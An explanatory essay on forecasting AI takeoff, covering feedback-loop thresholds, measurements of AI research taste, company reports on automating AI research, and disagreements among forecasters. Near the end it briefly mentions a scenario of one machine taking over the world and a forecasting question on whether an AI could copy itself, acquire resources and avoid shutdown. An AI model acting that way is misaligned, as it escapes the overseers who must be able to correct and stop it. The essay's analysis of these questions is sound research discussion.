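The first signs of self-sustaining progress would appear inside AI companies, which use their best systems before anyone else. The companies publish many figures about this use, and a takeoff model helps observers decide which ones matter. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating by itself, then compared the result with what companies report.

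### Three links in the loop

In the version they calibrate, the strength of the feedback loop is the product of three elasticities:

strength = (returns to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms)

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and compute for experiments each grow about threefold a year, and ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across published models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute.

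They found almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculated how strong the response would have to be for the product to exceed 1. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The threshold is a 15.4% increase in research effort per point of score. If algorithms get 1% better, the score rises by 0.065 points, which at that rate raises research effort by 1%. This is just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate even as ideas get harder to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

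The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. The threefold gain in algorithms is estimated from models released up to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year, which covers all stages of development. The threshold falls to about 7% with that figure and the same growth in research effort. It rises to about 18% with a 2.5-fold gain, which is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for large training runs.

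Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 23%. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the total, because it depends on how much they spend on each input. Cunningham and colleagues keep the threefold figure for now because running AI is probably still a small share of spending compared with staff and experiments.

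### How a fourfold uplift becomes 9%

For the actual gain per point, they used a survey of Anthropic staff in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical document that accompanies a model's release). Staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, studies had not shown a clear gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is

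4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9%. To average 15% by the same method, staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Redwood Research also doubts it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing. In a separate METR (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, which would imply only about 4% per point. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated such gains before.

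Another estimate is based on Anthropic's code output. Its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from this increase that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher could achieve, if each line is as useful as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The takeoff model uses total research effort, which depends on compute as well as staff, so even an accurate figure for staff productivity would be the wrong input. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is about 3% per point. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

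However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues also conclude that gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it, but they cite this same calibration, so their conclusion is not independent support.

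Controlled experiments would be more reliable than surveys, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) found that many developers would no longer take part in its productivity study because they didn't want to work without AI. The study probably lost some of the people AI helped most, so its results would understate how much AI raises productivity.

Researchers also disagree about how much individual productivity matters to overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a roughly fortyfold uplift in individual productivity, about ten times what it observed. The Redwood author guesses that fivefold would be enough. The answer depends partly on how well labour can substitute for compute (σ).

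### Comparing experimental choices with those of experts

Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste for later work. *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, measures one part of it, which is how well an AI system chooses experiments and interprets the results once it is given a problem.

The eight tasks resemble work at AI companies, such as selecting data to train a language model. The system under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single chip and reports the result. This keeps programming skill from affecting the comparison. The system continues planning experiments until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

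Each system's score is its compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result and the AI needs 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4 scored 0.03. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration when they ignored computing time and compared only the quality of each system's final solution. By that measure, performance doubled about every 15 months throughout. Recent systems have become much quicker at matching a given result, but their best results have not improved any faster than before.

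The tasks also give quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or more, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. They classified 540 of the AI systems' solutions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't invent one either. The AI systems might do better with larger budgets, since an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 and a human attempt cost $9,123.

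To use these results in forecasts, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the multiplier with the ECI. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the ECI, compared with every 15.7 points before. Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the AI Futures model imply a doubling about every 8 points. Changing this to 4.6 points raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%.

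This assumes that the recent trend continues and that AI improves just as quickly at the parts of taste that *TasteVal* leaves out, such as deciding which problems are worth solving. The 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure, so the data don't rule out that his settings were about right.

### Two figures close to 15%

A doubling every 4.6 points is a rate of ln 2 / 4.6, or 0.151 per point. This is close to Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 0.154, but the threshold applies to total research effort, whereas *TasteVal* measures how much more an AI system gets out of its experiments, which are only one input to research.

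Combining the two requires spending shares. If companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs, an input's share of research spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then roughly

γS_K + 0.151 S_E > 0.154

S_K is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and S_E is the share that goes to AI-directed experiments. γ measures how much one extra ECI point improves the work an AI researcher does with the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, using estimates from 2023.

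Suppose γ is 0.2. If a company has no human researchers and divides its spending equally between AI researchers and experiments, the left side is 0.176 and the loop sustains itself. If it divides its spending equally among human researchers, AI researchers and experiments, the left side is 0.117, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn's more optimistic result assumes the first kind of company, which has fully automated its research. Present companies are closer to the second kind. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model.

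### What companies report

Anthropic calculates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. It acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

The closest quantity in a takeoff model is the share of research tasks that AI can do. In Tadepalli's formula, automating 26% of tasks makes research at most 1.35 times as fast if work on one task can't replace work on another, and at most about 2.2 times as fast at his preferred elasticity of substitution, 0.61. But the measured share may differ from the model's. If Claude does many minor projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted, 26% overstates how much human work it has replaced.

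In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI defined the goal and judged its own success, and meeting the goal does not provide a value for any of the elasticities.

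OpenAI's figure of a hundredfold increase in compute for coding AI would be more useful if OpenAI also published coding AI's current share of research compute. An increase from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect the feedback loop, but one from 0.3% to 30% would change it considerably.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

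Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration. On 9 November 2026, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet this threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current ones.

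All these figures are self-reported. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### A faster pace with growing inputs

Public evidence as of September 2026 did not clearly show that progress was still speeding up. In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that the rate of progress had not kept rising and that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. A single advance like this can raise the rate of progress once without making it keep rising, so the two findings are compatible.

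METR then studied Anthropic's unreleased models, with access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR's main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

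METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this figure very uncertain. METR's wider range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model claimed to be about twelve times as productive as without AI, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

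METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

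METR's result counts against Naam's reading, at least for one company, but it does not show that the acceleration would continue without more staff or chips. Suppose research effort has to triple each year to keep progress steady. If new staff and chips provide that tripling and better AI adds another 50%, progress accelerates. But if the company then stops adding staff and chips, effort grows by only 50% a year and progress slows.

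Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed its twofold threshold when METR published its report. Her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident about this.

### Observations that would separate the positions

Several kinds of data would help to show whether the loop can sustain itself:

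- **Spending shares.** Companies could publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Only salaries and experiments have even rough public estimates. If γ is 0.3, AI researchers would have to take more than half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold without help from better taste. If γ is 0.15, even all of it would not quite be enough.
- **Efficiency growth inside laboratories.** Outsiders have little data on how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024, so they can't tell whether algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year. Companies could also report the gains at several sizes of training run, to show whether new algorithms still help large runs more than small ones.
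- **Experiments that vary compute or staff.** A company could run the trial of random compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill proposed and vary staff as well. If extra staff achieve little without extra chips, automated researchers will probably face the same limit. Adding AI labour instead of people would make the experiment cheaper. The cheapest substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
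- **Trials of successive models.** A company could randomly assign teams to an older or a newer model and compare how much research they complete. This would measure the gain per ECI point directly, and because every team would have AI, researchers would have less reason to refuse to take part.

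## Whether a shared model brings forecasters together

Better data on the feedback loop would do little to settle disagreements if forecasters kept their conclusions and found new reasons for them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project are a good test of whether forecasters do this, because they use the same equations and publish many of the values each enters.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland

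Their model first predicts when an Automated Coder, which could replace a project's coding staff, will arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, gives the model's median dates and each man's own forecast, adjusted for what the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised those forecasts in April.

| Median date for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
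|---|---|---|
| Model with his inputs, December 2025 | 2029 | Late 2030 |
| His own forecast, December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| His own forecast, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The April update lists the earlier forecasts as late 2029 and early 2032, slightly sooner than the December post does. Both men looked at the same evidence and moved in the same direction by similar amounts, so on either set of dates the gap between them narrowed only a little, to two years.

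Much of that evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The forecasters had put its doubling time at 5.5 months. In April Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland differ much more about how long the horizon must be before AI can replace a coding staff, which nobody has measured. Kokotajlo had required AI to succeed at 80% of three-year tasks, and in April he cut this to one-year tasks because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Lifland's estimate when the takeoff model was new was about 130 years. Getting from three years to 130 takes 5.4 doublings, or two and a half years at 5.5 months each. The difference in their forecasts is smaller than that because both men expect the doublings to get shorter.

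Some of the gap comes from adjustments outside the model. In December Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data, while Kokotajlo added one year.

Improving the model had earlier widened the gap between its results for the two men. With Lifland's median inputs, the predicted date for a superhuman coder, a similar milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, one of the forecasters, evidently Kokotajlo, said his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

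A measurement brought some of Lifland's and Kokotajlo's inputs closer together in August. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, early results from P-Zero Research's tests of AI's research taste led Lifland to raise his figure from 2.1 to 2.3 for how quickly that taste improves. Kokotajlo kept his at 3. Lifland also raised his estimate of how much more a top researcher learns from each experiment than a median one, from 3.7 times to 4 times, which matches Kokotajlo's figure.

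Kokotajlo and Lifland already agreed more closely on the speed of takeoff than on dates. Around the model's release, Kokotajlo's median time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was a year and a half, and Lifland's was two years. Both expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years from 43% to 60%, mostly because the model leaves out automated hardware research and production. Kokotajlo wrote that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about the parameters.

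Even these close colleagues had not fully agreed on what they were forecasting. Until August, some of them assumed that nothing would slow AI development, although their published notes implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. They now forecast what will happen if progress is as fast as technically feasible.

A common scale at least makes it easier to compare views. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking more closely at his own numbers, he decided he was close to Lifland on both milestones, and said his views were not very stable on reflection.

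### Three verdicts about different events

Other modellers' results differ much more, but they were answering different questions. In August 2025 Davidson and Houlden put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at about 60%. Tadepalli found one in 49% of his simulations, and Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain acceleration.

| Kind of difference | Davidson and Houlden | Tadepalli | Cunningham and colleagues |
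|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: the event | At least three years of AI progress within one year | Growth that keeps speeding up with chips and staff fixed | Present feedback strong enough to speed up growth with outside inputs fixed |
| Definition: the starting point | AI already does all the research | AI does a rising share of research tasks | AI as of 2026 |
| Structure: what better AI adds | The equivalent of more researchers | A wider range of tasks and more work per chip | Higher research productivity per point on a capability index |
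| Structure: limits | Returns fall to zero at a ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling in the calibration |
| Parameter: strength of feedback, with a threshold of 1 | 1.2 at the start, from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.07 | About 0.6 |

The last figure for Cunningham and colleagues comes from dividing their estimated gain of 9% per index point by the 15% needed. The three numbers in that row measure different loops, so a reader can't average them or treat one as a correction of another.

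A single course of events could fit all three verdicts. Suppose today's loop is too weak to sustain itself. AI later takes over all research, and software at first improves ten times as fast as before, but each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. If software doubled every 7.2 months before automation, the next ten doublings take about eleven and a half months. Ten doublings equal roughly six years of software progress at the old rate, or three years of AI progress if software accounts for half of it. This meets Davidson and Houlden's definition but not Tadepalli's, because research slows throughout the year.

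The term "intelligence explosion" adds to the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. In Tadepalli's equations, lasting acceleration always leads to infinity, so he doesn't have to choose which of the two the term means. In a model with a ceiling, research can accelerate for a while, but the acceleration doesn't last and capabilities don't reach infinity.

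Some differences would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Tadepalli derives his feedback from a model of research tasks, which lets him use historical data but requires more assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues measure the overall response of research to better AI without explaining how it arises. The analyses also use different rates of algorithmic improvement, 2.5-fold a year for Tadepalli and threefold for Cunningham and colleagues. These rates don't explain their different results, because the threefold rate would raise Tadepalli's efficiency returns to about 1.28, while the 2.5-fold rate would put Cunningham and colleagues' result further below their threshold.

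The three analyses were also not developed independently. Tadepalli thanks Davidson and several of Cunningham's co-authors for feedback on his paper, and all three analyses start from Jones's equation for producing ideas. Such contact helps modellers understand each other, but it makes any agreement among them weaker evidence that the equation is right.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky after the debate

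Hanson still objected mainly to locality. Reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, he accepted that machines would probably become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, but he found it hard to believe that one machine, built by a small project, could go within weeks from being weaker than a person to being able to take over the world.

In 2017 he argued that this scenario was the main justification for working on AI risk so early, because people could deal with more gradual problems once they understood the systems better. But he thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky did. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he said it combined several unlikely assumptions, including that one system would find a far better way of improving itself than anyone else had, and that its owners would fail to notice.

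A high value of *r* would not answer this objection, since hundreds of competing companies could share the resulting growth. Hanson was more interested in how lumpy innovation is, meaning how much progress comes from a few large advances. In 2018 he looked at how unevenly citations are spread across research papers and saw no sign that AI was unusual. Citations are only a rough measure of a discovery's effect, though. Gundlach and colleagues' later results on the transformer are more direct evidence, and they suggest that AI progress is lumpier than Hanson's citation data indicated.

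Yudkowsky returned to takeoff speeds in a long written exchange with Paul Christiano in 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly before it became overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky thought it might not. Each could explain the other's view, but they had trouble finding something to bet on. Their clearest disagreement was about the last few years before superintelligence, when it might be too late for the winner to collect. Yudkowsky's view also implied few definite predictions about earlier years.

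Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their probabilities differed. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-level scores. If we take the figures as 8% and 16%, someone who had considered both men equally credible would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, because the result was twice as likely on his view. If no AI had succeeded, the same person would have moved only from 50% to about 52% in Christiano's favour.

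That counts in Yudkowsky's favor, but it does little to settle the takeoff debate. Neither man had derived his probability from a model of takeoff, and an AI could win a medal whether takeoff is gradual or sudden.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky is known to have accepted *r*, σ or the effective-compute gap as his crux. Yudkowsky came closest in 2013, when he focused on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, though he doubted that a model predicting no foom would convince him. The three later quantities may still represent well what the two argued about, but we have no evidence that a new estimate of any of them would change either's conclusion.

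### When the shape of the curve sets the date

A forecaster can also build a conclusion into a model without noticing. The most criticized example was in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the model published with *AI 2027*. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. A pseudonymous critic pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date and that changing the starting point hardly affects the result.

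A rough calculation shows why, assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that AI needs a horizon of one working month, or about 10,000 minutes.

| Horizon today | Months needed with steady doublings | Months needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 | 28 |
| 15 seconds | 69 | 36 |
| 15 milliseconds | 114 | 42 |

How capable AI is today matters a great deal if every doubling takes the same amount of time. But if each doubling takes less time than the last, infinitely many fit into 45 months, and an AI that could barely do anything would reach the target only about a year after one that could do 15 minutes of work. Better measurements of current AI would then make little difference to the forecast, so someone who disputes it has to dispute the curve.

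Lifland accepted several of the critic's points about errors and unclear explanations and awarded a $500 bounty for them. He didn't accept that the model was too complicated, since he thought it important to include a best guess for every relevant factor. The forecasters also defended the general shape of the curve, arguing that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the time horizon must eventually become infinite. But this argument doesn't show when the curve starts to bend, or by how much.

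The choice between an accelerating and a steady trend still matters in the newer model. When Kokotajlo switched from an accelerating trend to a steady one and kept his other inputs, the model's date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. That five-year difference is more than twice the gap between his and Lifland's forecasts in April. With a shorter doubling time of about four months, the steady trend gave 2030, so the shorter doubling time partly offset the delay.

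In August, partly because of this dispute, the forecasters added two other ways to predict the milestone that are less sensitive to the disputed curve. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him more confident.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The August update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the results of a simplified version before choosing his inputs for programming speed.

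Complexity makes such problems harder to find. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with eight in its own simpler model, and warns that a complex model can fit past data too closely and be harder to understand. A smaller model leaves out more, but an outsider can more easily see which assumption produces its result.

Readers may also give a precise date more authority than the forecasters intended. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the events in *AI 2027* roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. Changing the dates would have required a lot of rewriting. The accompanying timelines and takeoff forecasts therefore had only a limited influence on the story and mainly explained the team's reasoning. A reader could easily have assumed that the team calculated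 the dates first and then wrote the story around them.

Newspapers made similar mistakes when the forecasts changed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that articles about the new model contained substantial errors, including a Guardian article with a headline about an expert delaying the possible destruction of humanity.

### Finding errors in a written model

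The same openness that exposed the *AI 2027* model to criticism made it possible to repair. The forecasters could divide the five-year change in its prediction for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's median inputs, into separate causes:

- New parameter estimates, mostly about the time horizon, added about one year.
- A smaller effect from AI helping with research before full automation added about two years.
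- Slower projected growth in a leading company's staff and compute added about one year.
- Treating experimental compute as a separate input to research added about one year.

The two-year change came partly from fixing a programming bug and accounting for diminishing returns, which the forecasters had overlooked in the old model. Someone who had only said "around 2027" could have made the same mistake for years without anyone noticing. The forecasters report that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

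An explicit model can also show whether a disagreement is worth pursuing. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast. He subtracted one to count only the gain, and assumed this gain doubled every five months until programmers were 20 times as fast. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If AI currently makes them only 1.7 times as fast, the wait is less than three months longer. If the gain instead doubles every seven and a half months, the wait is almost eleven months longer. In this simple model, two people who disagree about both the current speedup and the doubling time should mostly discuss the doubling time.

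Written predictions can also be scored. In April the forecasters judged that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in August they estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. They also recorded predictions that were wrong, such as the consolidation of Chinese AI projects. But the forecasters were assessing their own predictions, whereas Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the core assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with events, as happens in climate modelling and economics.

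Such checks might not make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. They still disagree substantially even when they use the same definitions.

### An experiment in finding cruxes

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether searching for cruxes brings people's views closer together. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group was made up of AI experts who were worried about this, and the other of sceptics, mainly "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants discussed their reasons and looked for questions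 that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median probability of catastrophe was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by about one point, or 5%.

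This study was about catastrophe rather than takeoff speed, and the participants did not build a shared mathematical model. There were also few of them, and their views were extremely far apart at the start. Still, they had time, incentives and help to find the evidence that mattered most, and they came to understand each other's arguments better but did not agree. Kokotajlo and Lifland started much closer together, so their modest differences are poor evidence that a model could have closed a gap this wide.

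The groups were much closer on a broader question. When the institute asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The sceptics also thought that advanced AI could cause severe harm, but they expected the worst effects to take much longer to arrive.
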